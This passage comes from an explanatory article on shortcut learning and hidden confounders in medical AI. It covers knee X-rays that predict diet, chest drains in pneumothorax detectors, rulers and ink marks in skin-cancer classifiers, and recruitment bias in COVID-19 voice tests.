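Falls do predict fractures, but a doctor who already knows about a fall may count it twice if the image model's prediction also reflects it. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's output with the patient traits as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model trained on both together, a small but statistically significant loss (p = 0.01).

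### Beer and beans from a knee X-ray

Matching can't reveal a confounder that nobody recorded. An implausible target can, at least in principle, because it needs no list of suspects.

Hill and colleagues used knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project whose participants had reported their diets when they enrolled. According to Witherspoon's *Beer, beans, and medicine* (2025), the dataset had more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients from five sites. The team trained one small standard image network to predict whether a patient avoided beer and another to predict whether a patient avoided refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

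This is a negative control, a test that should fail if the model uses only legitimate evidence. If drinking beer leaves no trace in the knee joint, the AUC should be close to 0.5. The authors rule out luck, so the films must reveal something else that is associated with beer drinking. The clinic where each film was taken would be enough to explain the result. Suppose that 70% of the people who avoid beer went to clinic A, but only 40% of the drinkers did (again, made-up figures). By the formula used earlier for the pneumonia data, a rule that only recognises clinic A would have an AUC of (1 + 0.7 − 0.4)/2, or 0.65.

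In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024), Koback, Hill and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same collection of X-rays, and it identified the clinical centre with over 95% accuracy. They also found that patients' characteristics and outcomes differed between centres. Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth Study Shows AI Could Be ‘Double-Edged Sword’ in Medical Research*, which quotes Hill and Schilling, lists race, gender, city and scanner model as the variables behind the diet predictions. The year of the X-ray was also predictable. But Koback, Hill and colleagues warn, in a passage quoted in Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, that a model's ability to learn such a variable doesn't mean it uses that variable when trained for another task.

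### Why removing one cue was not enough

Health Imaging reports that the models still picked up other patterns after the team removed differences in scanner manufacturer or site. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the attempts to remove such cues as only marginally successful.

One would expect this when cues overlap. City, scanner, year, race and sex can each be associated with diet and with one another, so a model that loses one can recover much of the same information from the rest. Hill and colleagues conclude that preprocessing can't simply remove the features behind the shortcut.

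More recently, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of redundancy in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*. They trained networks to tell whether American patients had public or private health insurance, and the best network had an AUC of 0.70 on the larger of two datasets. They then divided each X-ray into nine squares and trained a different network, which had scored 0.668 on whole images, with one square blanked out. The AUC stayed between 0.651 and 0.667, whichever square was missing. With only one square left, it was still between 0.59 and 0.64, so no crop would have removed the signal.

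### The objection that diet really does show in the knee

If men drink more beer than women, and a knee X-ray shows the patient's sex, then a network can predict beer drinking from anatomy. Age and body build could work the same way. Such an association might also hold at another clinic, which would make beer drinking a less implausible target than it sounds.

Hill and colleagues don't deny that personal traits carried some of the signal, but Hill told Dartmouth Health that the problem goes beyond race and gender, because the network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. By their own caveat, though, this doesn't show that the diet models used such information. The attempts to remove confounders don't settle the question either. If removing the scanner and site information barely helps, other traces of the clinic may have taken over, or sex and build may have supplied most of the signal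 from the start. The 0.73 therefore doesn't measure how much information leaks from the equipment.

Their narrower conclusion still holds despite the objection. Whether the network predicted beer drinking through the patient's sex or through the scanner, it did not detect an effect of beer on knees. A good AUC doesn't rule out either route, so a researcher who claims that a new trait is visible in an X-ray has to rule out both by other means.

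Chen and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They excluded films showing disease or medical devices, and patients aged 65 or over, most of whom have public insurance whatever their income. They then tried to predict insurance from age, race and sex alone, and the best of five methods reached an AUC of 0.59, well short of 0.70. A network trained only on white patients scored 0.695. When they shuffled the insurance labels at random, the AUC fell to about 0.5, the level expected by chance.

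So those three traits probably don't account for the whole signal. But the comparison used only three broad age bands and left out body weight. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) found that networks can recognise age, sex and body mass index from a chest X-ray with AUCs of 0.9 or more, so more detailed information about age or build could explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues suspect that some of the signal is physiological, since their strongest result came from a single hospital. That is weak support, because a single hospital can have several scanners and departments, as the pneumonia study found at Mount Sinai.

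Adjusting for more traits might not settle the matter either. *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (2025) uses data from a large, respected survey to show apparent support for a deliberately far-fetched hypothesis about drug use, even after adjusting for more than 20 confounders.

### From an absurd target to a real one

Even if the knee films carry traces of the clinic or the scanner, a model trained to grade arthritis on them may not use those traces. Epidemiologists have long used negative controls to look for hidden confounding. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper, requires the control to be subject to the same confounding as the relationship under study. Diet therefore meets this requirement only if the severity of arthritis also varies with the clinic or the scanner, much as diet does. The differences in outcomes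 between centres that Koback and colleagues found make that plausible.

A failed prediction doesn't rule out confounding either. If beer drinking were equally common at all five sites, a model predicting it could score 0.5 even if the site could be identified perfectly from the films. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's caveats, adds that two opposing biases can cancel out and hide a real problem. Developers should therefore try more than one absurd target and choose targets that differ between sites.

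Testing a diagnostic model on patients in whom a trait is not linked to the disease shows directly whether the model uses that trait. Jabbour and colleagues trained a network to diagnose heart failure on data in which patients with the disease were disproportionately over 63. On patients without that skew, its AUC was 0.66 (95% interval 0.54–0.77). They then took a network trained to recognise pneumonia on unskewed data, froze all but its last layer, and trained that layer on the same skewed heart failure X-rays. This network's AUC was 0.84 (0.73–0.92), so the X-rays contained usable signs of heart failure that the first network had largely failed to learn.

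## Collapsed lungs detected by their treatment

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets into the space between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray it appears as a dark strip along the edge of the lung, and a small one is easy to miss. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out and is easy to see on later X-rays. The drain is a consequence of the diagnosis, so it isn't a confounder in the strict sense. But a network trained to detect pneumothorax can score well by detecting drains, even though doctors have usually already diagnosed and treated the patients it finds that way.

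### Reading the missed cases

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found this shortcut in a public copy of CheXNet. The copy was trained on the NIH dataset, which labels 14 conditions but not drains. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were on films without a drain. Oakden-Rayner, a board-certified radiologist, then labelled the drains in the test set and found one in about 80% of the pneumothorax films. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

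The share of alarms that were correct was also higher with drains (0.90) than without (0.60). This is weaker evidence, because that share falls when a condition is rarer, even if the model is equally accurate on both kinds of film. Drained cases outnumbered undrained ones by four to one, and with the same number of false alarms in each group, that difference alone would lower the share from 0.90 to 0.69.

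The AUCs are also slightly inconsistent. If all three used the same films without pneumothorax, the overall figure would be the weighted average of the other two, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or 0.91. The overall figure probably comes from a somewhat different set of films. The gap itself is better supported, since *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the result with drain labels from a detector trained on another collection.

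Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called the problem hidden stratification. The data contain subgroups that nobody has labelled, and the model does much worse on some of them than it does on average. Here that subgroup is patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who are also in the most danger because the condition can kill but is usually benign once treated.

These models have been proposed for deciding which films a radiologist reads first. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) measured an average delay of an hour and a half before a radiologist at a Munich hospital reported a film with a pneumothorax, although reading one takes only a minute or two. A model that relied on drains would move treated patients to the front of the queue and leave some untreated ones waiting.

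### Are drained lungs just easier to read?

Doctors may monitor a small pneumothorax without draining it, so the undrained cases could be harder for anyone to see. The Munich data can be used to check this because the team recorded both the drains and the width of the gap between lung and chest wall. They had 677 films with a pneumothorax on one side and 2,302 with none, all of patients lying on their backs. About 75% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 13% of those without. By the same calculation as for the ruler, seeing a drain multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by about six.

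The drained cases were no larger than the undrained ones, presumably because the drains had already let out much of the air. The gap was under 1 cm in 40% of the drained cases and 41% of the undrained ones, and over 2 cm in 28% and 32%. Yet a prototype trained only on public data had an AUC of 0.77 for drained cases and 0.60 for undrained ones. When Rueckel and colleagues compared the undrained cases only with pneumothorax-free patients who had drains for other reasons, the prototype did no better than chance. The undrained cases were the same as before, so the difficulty of their X-rays can't explain the drop.

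### A shortcut that works at the next hospital

In the pneumonia study, recognising the hospital stopped helping the network when it was tested on X-rays from Indiana. But hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a network that detects the drain instead of the collapsed lung can score well on external tests as well as internal ones.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, show how this happens. They trained networks on CheXpert, a large public collection from Stanford. Two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled its films until they had 300 that showed both a pneumothorax and a drain. For NIH films, the team used Oakden-Rayner's labels. Each test paired 300 pneumothorax films with 300 films that had neither a pneumothorax nor a drain, and only the share of drained cases changed. These are the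 AUCs after training on 24,000 films:

| Pneumothorax films in the test | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 |

A developer who ran only the mixed tests would see the AUC fall from 0.810 to 0.744 and could easily blame unfamiliar scanners or patients. If most of the new hospital's cases had drains, the score would hardly drop, but for undrained patients it is 0.655. Increasing the training set from 4,000 films to 24,000 raised every score but narrowed the gap between drained and undrained cases only from 0.104 to 0.080 on CheXpert and from 0.171 to 0.156 on NIH. The films without pneumothorax never had drains, which makes the shortcut as effective as possible, so the gap would probably be smaller on a ward where many patients have drains for other reasons.

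### Three ways to look for hidden subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "error auditing" for the method that exposed the drains. It saves labelling work, because the auditor has to label only the subgroups that look suspicious. But the auditor must recognise a pattern in the errors, and a rare subgroup may produce too few errors for anyone to notice.

Another method, schema completion, has experts list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test set. The team applied it to the Australian hip fracture detector that had performed well in Badgeley and colleagues' matched test. The detector caught 98% of fractures overall, but 90% of subtle ones and 91% of those in one less common location. A detector that does well on matched patients can therefore still be weak on a subgroup. Schema completion finds problems only in the subgroups listed, so a list without drains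 would have missed the problem in CheXNet.

The team also tried to find subgroups automatically by clustering the network's internal features for every pneumothorax film in the test set. They used k-means, which sorts similar items into a chosen number of clusters. They tried two to five clusters, looked for pairs with very different error rates, and kept the pair whose centres were furthest apart. In the high-error cluster, 17% of the films had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster.

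The same procedure failed on MURA, a collection of bone X-rays labelled only normal or abnormal. A network trained on it had an AUC of 0.98 for abnormal films showing metal hardware and 0.76 for those showing worn joints. Clustering barely separated these two groups. Hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, and worn joints appeared in 12% and 8%. Clustering can therefore miss a difference of more than 0.2 in AUC, so failing to find a problem this way is weak evidence that none exists. Even when clustering works, as it did with the chest drains, someone still has to look at the clusters and work out what the films have in common, though newer tools automate more of the search.

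### A commercial model without the gap

Seah, Tang and colleagues tested a commercial product, Annalise CXR, on 2,557 chest X-ray studies in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021). Three chest radiologists labelled each study and could also see the patient's earlier and later scans. The AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 among patients without a drain. For tension pneumothorax, in which the heart and windpipe are pushed to one side, it was 0.997 overall and 0.998 among patients without a drain. The team also tested patients without fractures, without air under the skin, or who weren't upright. They had decided that a drop of 0.05 would matter clinically, and no subgroup had a drop close to that size.

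This was a fair test of whether a model relied on drains. Simple pneumothorax appeared in 101 of the 280 studies with a drain (36%) but only 65 of the 2,277 without one (3%), so a model could have used drains as a shortcut. A model that did so would have lost its advantage in the undrained subgroup, where drains could not distinguish patients with pneumothorax from those without it.

Seah and colleagues attribute this model's better performance to its labels. The company had trained it to detect 124 findings, one of which was drains, whereas the NIH labels came from software that searched radiology reports and didn't cover drains. The researchers point out that the largest drop, to 0.968, was in patients who weren't upright, and that this was the only one of the four subgroup properties without a training label. They admit that this evidence is circumstantial, since a pneumothorax is harder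 to see when the patient is lying down. Settling the question would require two copies of the network, one trained with drain labels and one without, and the study had only the finished model.

The test films came from the same population as the training films. This would be a serious weakness if the concern were that the model recognised hospitals, but it matters less here because the model can't use drains to detect collapsed lungs in the undrained subgroup, wherever the films come from. There is more reason for caution about the maker's role, because Annalise.ai funded the study and most of the researchers worked for it or were on secondment there. Oakden-Rayner was also a co-author and declared no interests.

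Later, *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* compared the same version of the software with radiologists' reports on 1,404 trauma patients, using CT scans as the reference. The software was better at finding pneumothorax (p = 0.007), but this overall result doesn't rule out that it partly relied on chest drains to do so.

The gap is avoidable, since one model works on undrained patients, but that result doesn't show which of the differences in labels, data and design avoided it. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* took the cruder approach of excluding every film with a drain. Its two systems still had AUCs above 0.94, so the films contain plenty of evidence besides the drain.

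### Newer models and unreliable drain labels

Models trained on X-rays together with their written reports also have this problem. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues tested six of them in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), and five detected pneumothorax better in images with drains than in images without. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUC of 0.45 for pneumothorax on another dataset, so it had little accuracy to lose when drains were absent.

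Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on the features of one of these six models and found a much smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without. But errors in the drain labels can hide a real gap by mixing the two groups together, and some of these labels were wrong. Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, had two people without medical training label about 3,500 NIH films, all of which showed a pneumothorax. A detector trained on those labels agreed well with a radiologist (AUC 0.90). For films without a pneumothorax, Pedersen and colleagues used labels from an automatic detector trained on this set. They looked at five of the images themselves, and three that were labelled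 as having no drain did have one. The detector also reported drains on 46% of the NIH test films without pneumothorax, which looks like too many given that the figure in Munich was 13%.

### Attempts to remove the shortcut

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built training data in which 75% of films with a pneumothorax showed a drain and 75% of films without a pneumothorax showed no drain. They then tested a standard network only on patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain, or a drain but no pneumothorax. Its AUC was 0.23, far worse than guessing, because it usually ranked the patient with the drain as more likely to have a pneumothorax.

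The researchers adjusted the network's scores without retraining it. They treated films with and without drains separately, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups, so that a drain no longer raised the estimated risk. The AUC rose to 0.73 on cases where the presence or absence of a drain is misleading, which means that the network had also learned real signs of pneumothorax. On cases where the presence or absence of a drain matches the diagnosis, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73. Two medical foundation models had a milder form of the same problem, and the adjustment raised their AUCs on the misleading cases from 0.57 and 0.64 to 0.87 and 0.89. The CheXpert test sets were small, at about 100 films. The method also requires a person or another model to identify whether each new film shows a drain.

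In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), a clinician told an AI coding agent that drains were a likely shortcut. The agent trained a drain detector, used it to label the NIH films, and then trained a pneumothorax model on balanced groups with a penalty for encoding drains. After accounting for the diagnosis, the correlation between the model's output and the presence of a drain fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The AUC on undrained films rose in all five test sets, with the largest gain at a hospital in Nagoya, from 0.701 to 0.898. However, the repair began with a clinician who already suspected drains, and the model still detects only 68% of undrained pneumothoraces at its default threshold.

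Rueckel and colleagues trained a second prototype on X-rays where annotators had traced the edge of the collapsed lung in every positive case, which directs the network to the disease itself. The AUC for undrained cases rose from 0.60 to 0.83, and the gap between drained and undrained cases shrank from 0.17 to 0.06. They suggest that outlines could also protect against confounders nobody has identified. The second prototype was also trained on X-rays from more hospitals, including a few from the Munich hospital that supplied the test images, so the outlines may not account for all of the improvement. Some of the drain bias remained, mostly for the smallest collapses, many of which were too small to trace.

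## Skin cancer classifiers, rulers and ink marks

Dermatologists tend to measure moles that worry them and often mark moles with ink before removing them. A ruler or an ink mark in a skin photograph is therefore a sign that a doctor suspected cancer, and a classifier can improve its score by detecting it. Unlike chest drains, which follow a diagnosis, these marks usually appear before anyone knows whether the mole is malignant.

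### The origin of the ruler story

The best-known example concerns a network that a Stanford team trained on about 129,000 images of skin lesions. In the team's test, it did as well as board-certified dermatologists. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist, told The Daily Beast that dermatologists mostly used a ruler when a lesion looked suspicious, so the network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained one. People who repeat this story usually cite a later paper that Novoa co-wrote, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018). The paper is a three-page reply to two letters about automated diagnosis and does not report an experiment.

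Novoa knew the data, so the story is credible. But the interview doesn't include a count of the rulers or a comparison of the same lesion with and without one. Some retellings also go further than the interview supports, claiming that the network detected rulers instead of cancer. A network can give some weight to rulers and still recognise melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, by its appearance.

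In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) give what they call a very rough count for the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, the public collection that most researchers in this field use. They found a ruler or similar measure in 13% of malignant images and 5% of benign ones. Seeing a ruler would then multiply the odds of cancer by 2.6, close to the factor of three in the made-up example at the start. But most images have no ruler, so a rule based only on the presence of a ruler would have an AUC of (1 + 0.13 − 0.05)/2, or 0.54.

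Rieger and colleagues also concluded from heatmaps that their networks had learned to use the rulers. Heatmaps are weak evidence of this. *CAMEO* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing skin conditions, notes that one common heatmap method responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges and so consistently highlights a ruler in the corner of the photograph. A more direct test is to add a mark to a photograph and see whether the classifier's score changes.

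### Adding ink and scale bars to the same moles

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, ran this test on a network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are close-ups taken through a skin microscope. The team photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with marks from a violet surgical pen. They also cropped the inked photographs to remove the marks. The last column below shows specificity as a number of moles.

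| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | False alarms (of 107) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 | 17 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 | 58 |
| Ink cropped away | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 | 3 |

Ink more than tripled the false alarms. The moles were the same with and without ink, so differences between patients can't explain the change. The AUC fell much less than the specificity because ink raised the scores of many moles and left much of their ranking unchanged. But in a clinic the alarm threshold is fixed, so 41 more people with harmless moles would have been flagged.

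The network didn't need ink to find melanoma, since it caught 22 of the 23 without it. But 23 melanomas are too few to tell whether ink makes a missed cancer more or less likely. The results for the cropped images are harder to interpret than those for the other two sets, because cropping also removes the surrounding skin and makes the mole fill more of the picture. The cropped images led to fewer false alarms than the photographs that never had ink, so removing the ink can't be the whole reason for the improvement.

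Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common in the melanoma images used for training. That would make the network's response to ink a learned shortcut, but the experiment doesn't establish that it is one. Some melanomas contain blue tones, so a network might react to violet ink even if it had never seen any in training.

Scale bars had an even larger effect. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial product, on 130 lesions with the same mix of moles and melanomas. They digitally added six scale bars in the styles of different manufacturers, one at a time. Without a bar, specificity was 87.9% and the AUC was 0.953. Four bars reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the product classified every benign mole as a melanoma. Two bars also lowered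 the AUC significantly, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is close to guessing. No bar changed sensitivity significantly.

The differences suggest that the network responded to details of particular bars. If it had simply learned to associate rulers with cancer, it should have reacted to all six. Some bars may have resembled those in its training images, or others may have been unlike anything it had seen. A developer who tested only one harmless bar would have wrongly concluded that the rest were harmless too.

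This kind of problem may not show up in the AUC. Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021), in *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, tested the same product on 233 lesions after adding the dark corners that a skin microscope can leave around a picture. Small and medium corners made little difference. Large ones lowered the specificity from 96.5% to 87.9% (21 false alarms instead of 6 among 173 benign lesions), while the AUC went from 0.961 to 0.962.

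Both Winkler studies advise doctors to keep such marks out of images meant for a network. This advice is sensible, but it only helps with marks that someone has thought to test.

### Hiding the mole

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, looked for cues without first naming them. They hid more and more of the lesion and measured how well a network could still classify it, a negative control much like the beer test on knee X-rays. They used 2,594 ISIC images, resized to 299 × 299 pixels, and made four versions:

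1. The whole image.
2. The lesion blacked out, with its outline and the surrounding skin still visible.
3. A black rectangle over the lesion, which hides the outline but still reveals the size.
4. A black box of at least 250 × 250 pixels, meant to hide the size as well. It covers 70% of the image when the lesion is in the centre.

For each version they trained new networks on ten random splits of the data, always with the same kind of covering in training and testing. The follow-up study, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the experiment after replacing everything outside the lesion with the same average background in every image. These were the AUCs:

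| What the network could see | Original background | Same background in every image |
|---|---|---|
| Whole lesion | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Outline only | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Rectangle | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Large box | 0.711 | 0.598 |

A network trained on images with the lesion hidden and the original background kept had an AUC of 0.711, compared with 0.863 for the ordinary network. Chance is 0.5, so the network without lesions kept 58% of the ordinary network's margin over chance. The ordinary network may get much less than 58% of its skill from the background, because it can also learn from the lesion. As a check, the team trained a network on completely black images, and its AUC was 0.5.

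The cues also worked outside ISIC. Training on ISIC and testing on the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a separate teaching collection of 872 images, gave an AUC of 0.835 with whole images and 0.715 with the large box over the lesion. The cues that carried over could be habits that photographers share or real medical information around the lesion, but probably not a quirk of a single camera. On the Atlas cases that dermatologists rate as hardest, hiding the lesion made hardly any difference, which suggests that the network had learned little about those lesions.

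### Did a network beat dermatologists without seeing the mole?

Bissoto and colleagues point out that 0.711 is higher than the AUC of 0.67 that dermatologists achieved in an earlier benchmark, but the two scores aren't comparable because the test images differed. The 157 German dermatologists judged 100 ISIC images, 80 of moles and 20 of melanomas. The networks were tested on other ISIC images, which also included seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth.

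AUCs can vary widely between sets of images. On the Atlas, a seven-point checklist that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma had an AUC of 0.917, probably because the Atlas's editors had chosen many of the cases as good teaching examples. Dermatologists had an AUC of 0.67 on other images, but the difference doesn't show that the checklist is far better than the doctors who use it. A fair comparison of dermatologists and networks would need both to classify the same images. Even then, the doctors would be at a disadvantage, because the networks had trained on boxed images from the same collection and could learn patterns specific to it.

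The box also revealed something about the lesion's size and position. The team used a bigger box for lesions that didn't fit the standard one, so the network could still recognise very large lesions, and melanomas tend to be larger than benign moles. The box was centred on the lesion, so it showed where the lesion was in the picture.

In the follow-up, when every image had the same background, almost the only remaining differences between images were the size and position of the box, and the network's AUC was 0.598. Size and position therefore probably account for some of the 0.711, and the skin and artefacts in the background for much of the rest. Bissoto and colleagues also found that the networks trained on boxed images grouped lesions by size and position. Size is a legitimate sign of melanoma, but the archive's photographs have no common scale, so a lesion that fills the picture may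 just be a small one photographed close up.

Some of the background may also be legitimate evidence. The 2019 paper argues that no medically useful information remains once the lesion is hidden, but the 2020 paper allows that the surrounding skin may contain some. Skin shows a patient's age, for example, and older people get more melanomas. The experiment therefore shows that a network can predict malignancy without the lesion, but not that everything it uses is spurious.

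### Seven artefacts and many weak cues

To find out what the background contained, Bissoto and colleagues hand-labelled all 3,466 images from the two collections in 2020 for seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. Networks detected them easily. In the ISIC images, the AUC was 0.98 for rulers, ink and patches, and still 0.88 for rulers when a box hid 90% of the picture. But each artefact correlated only modestly with malignancy, so no single one could explain how well networks classified the boxed images.

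One possible explanation is that the networks combine many weak cues. If each cue has an AUC of 0.55 on its own, about the same as rulers in the rough count above, and the cues are independent and normally distributed, seven of them together reach an AUC of about 0.63, and twenty reach about 0.71. None of the twenty would look alarming in a table of correlations. Real cues overlap, so it would take more of them to reach the same AUCs.

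The other explanation is that the important cues weren't on the list. Bissoto and colleagues think this is more likely, and suggest that the cues could be differences in equipment or procedure that a person can't see but a network can easily detect. This is plausible, given that the network in the pneumonia study could recognize hospitals. Their experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations, and both could be true. In either case, balancing the data for rulers alone would leave most of the problem in place.

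*ICON decomposition* (2026), a study of a method for finding shortcuts, reports correlations for a much larger ISIC collection of 25,331 images. Rulers correlated with melanoma at 0.18. Red colour, which few people would think of as an artefact, correlated slightly more strongly with benign moles, at 0.22.

### Trap sets

Bissoto and colleagues then built "trap sets", in which artefacts correlate with diagnosis more strongly than in the original data, and in opposite directions in training and testing. For example, if rulers mostly appear with cancer in the training images, they mostly appear with benign lesions in the test images. A network that relies on rulers will then do badly, while one that relies on the lesion should be unaffected.

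The networks did very well on their training and validation images but poorly on the trap test. A large network had an AUC of 0.526, close to chance, and a smaller one had 0.447, worse than chance. The same networks scored 0.785 and 0.722 on the Atlas, so they had learned something useful about lesions, but the artefacts outweighed it when the two conflicted. The researchers strengthened the correlations on purpose, so these scores show what can happen when artefact cues are strong. They don't measure how much a network trained on ordinary ISIC data relies on those cues.

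The team also tried to remove the bias with a method called Learning Not to Learn. It adds small classifiers trained to detect each artefact from the network's internal features, then adjusts those features to make the artefacts harder to detect. For the smaller network, this raised the trap score only from 0.447 to 0.514, but it raised the Atlas score from 0.722 to 0.760. Replacing the background gave a higher trap score, 0.624, but lowered the Atlas score to 0.705. Background replacement also can't remove hair, gel bubbles or rulers that lie across the lesion.

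### Coloured patches on benign moles

Some artefacts correlate much more strongly with the diagnosis. Rieger and colleagues found coloured patches beside the lesion in about half of the benign images in a larger ISIC set, and in none of the malignant ones. Researchers variously describe these patches as band-aids, bandages and calibration patches. A network that learns from these data that a patch always means a benign lesion may miss a melanoma next to one, which is the opposite of the danger from ink.

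Rieger and colleagues located the patches automatically by their colour and added a penalty to the loss whenever the network gave them importance. The AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89 on images without patches and from 0.93 to 0.94 on all images. A network trained without any patched images scored 0.88 and 0.93 respectively, so the penalty was only slightly better than leaving those images out.

We can learn little about the danger from these scores, though, because the test set had no malignant lesions with patches. The network trained without patched images also scored higher when the test set included them, so a learned shortcut isn't necessary to explain the higher score on all images. The patched moles may have been easy to recognise as benign.

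*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) measured the effect of the patches more directly. Its network correctly classified 87.5% of benign lesions with a patch but only 61.5% of those without. The researchers covered the patches in ten images with clean skin from elsewhere in the same image. They then compared how the network processed each original and its cleaned copy, found the layer most responsible for the difference and edited its weights. Accuracy fell to 62.5% with a patch and barely changed, at 61.0%, without one, so the gap shrank from 26 points to 1.5. Ordinary retraining on 20 cleaned images left a gap of 11.5 points.

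That method needs somebody to know about the patches. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) found them without specifying them in advance. They trained a vision-language model, which describes images in words, to propose descriptions that distinguish one image from another. The model was trained on unlabelled nature photographs, but when they applied it to ISIC images, its descriptions included the patches. Of the images it flagged, 95.5% had a patch, and it found 83.4% of all patched images. After the team removed the flagged images and retrained a simple classifier, the rate of patch-induced errors on malignant images fell from 74.9% to 59.9%, which is still very high. The descriptions make the cue visible, but someone still has to decide that a patch is irrelevant to the diagnosis and that a dark border is relevant.

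Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, trained a classifier on images with patches in half of the benign cases but in only ten of 1,800 malignant ones. In the test set, patches were equally common in both. They gave GPT-4o a short description of each kind of lesion, rather than of the artefact, and asked it which of the regions that influenced the classifier were irrelevant. They then retrained the classifier with a penalty for using those regions. Accuracy rose in the group where it had been lowest, and average accuracy did not fall.

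GPT-4o rejected nearly everything outside the lesion, including regions without a patch, so the penalty can also discourage a network from using faint shadows or reflections that nobody listed. However, the penalty also discards any real evidence in the surrounding skin, and it can't remove a cue that covers the lesion itself, such as a colour tint across the whole photograph.

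## Voice tests for COVID-19 and the effect of recruitment

Who takes part in a study can also introduce a confounder, as happened when researchers tried to detect COVID-19 from people's voices. From 2020 on, they trained models on recordings of coughs, breathing and speech, hoping to let anyone with a phone test themselves. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (2024), Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues found 93 papers published by July 2022 that reported evidence that such detection works. Of these, 75 reported a score (AUC or a similar measure) above 0.75, and 44 reported one above 0.90.

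Researchers already had reasons to doubt the voice tests. Pigoli, Baker and colleagues point out in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning* (2022) that one early study took its uninfected participants from countries with few cases, so a model could score well by telling countries apart. Han, Xia and colleagues deliberately added biases to their own data in *Sounds of COVID-19* (2022), and their scores rose. Models trained on one dataset did markedly worse on another, according to *A summary of the ComParE COVID-19 challenges*.

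The British government therefore commissioned a much larger dataset to check the claims. People who had just taken a COVID-19 test used their own phone or computer to record themselves reading a sentence aloud, breathing out sharply three times, coughing once and then coughing three times. The final data cover 67,842 people who took part between March 2021 and March 2022. All had a result from a PCR test, the standard laboratory test, and 23,514 tested positive.

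### Two ways into the study

Participants came from two testing programmes. The REACT-1 survey tested a random sample of people in England, most of them well. NHS Test and Trace mainly tested people who had symptoms, had been close to someone infected or had a positive rapid test. *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* (Budd, Baker and colleagues, 2022) explains that the organisers used Test and Trace to find enough infected people. After a small pilot, they did not invite people with negative Test and Trace results until September 2021.

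Pigoli and colleagues counted the 37,018 usable participants up to late November 2021:

| Recruited through | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 |

A rule based only on the recruitment channel would have an AUC of (1 + 0.988 − 0.040)/2, or 0.97, by the formula used for the pneumonia data. A recording can contain clues to the channel, such as a cough or a blocked nose, because about 95% of the Test and Trace participants reported symptoms, compared with 22% of those from REACT-1.

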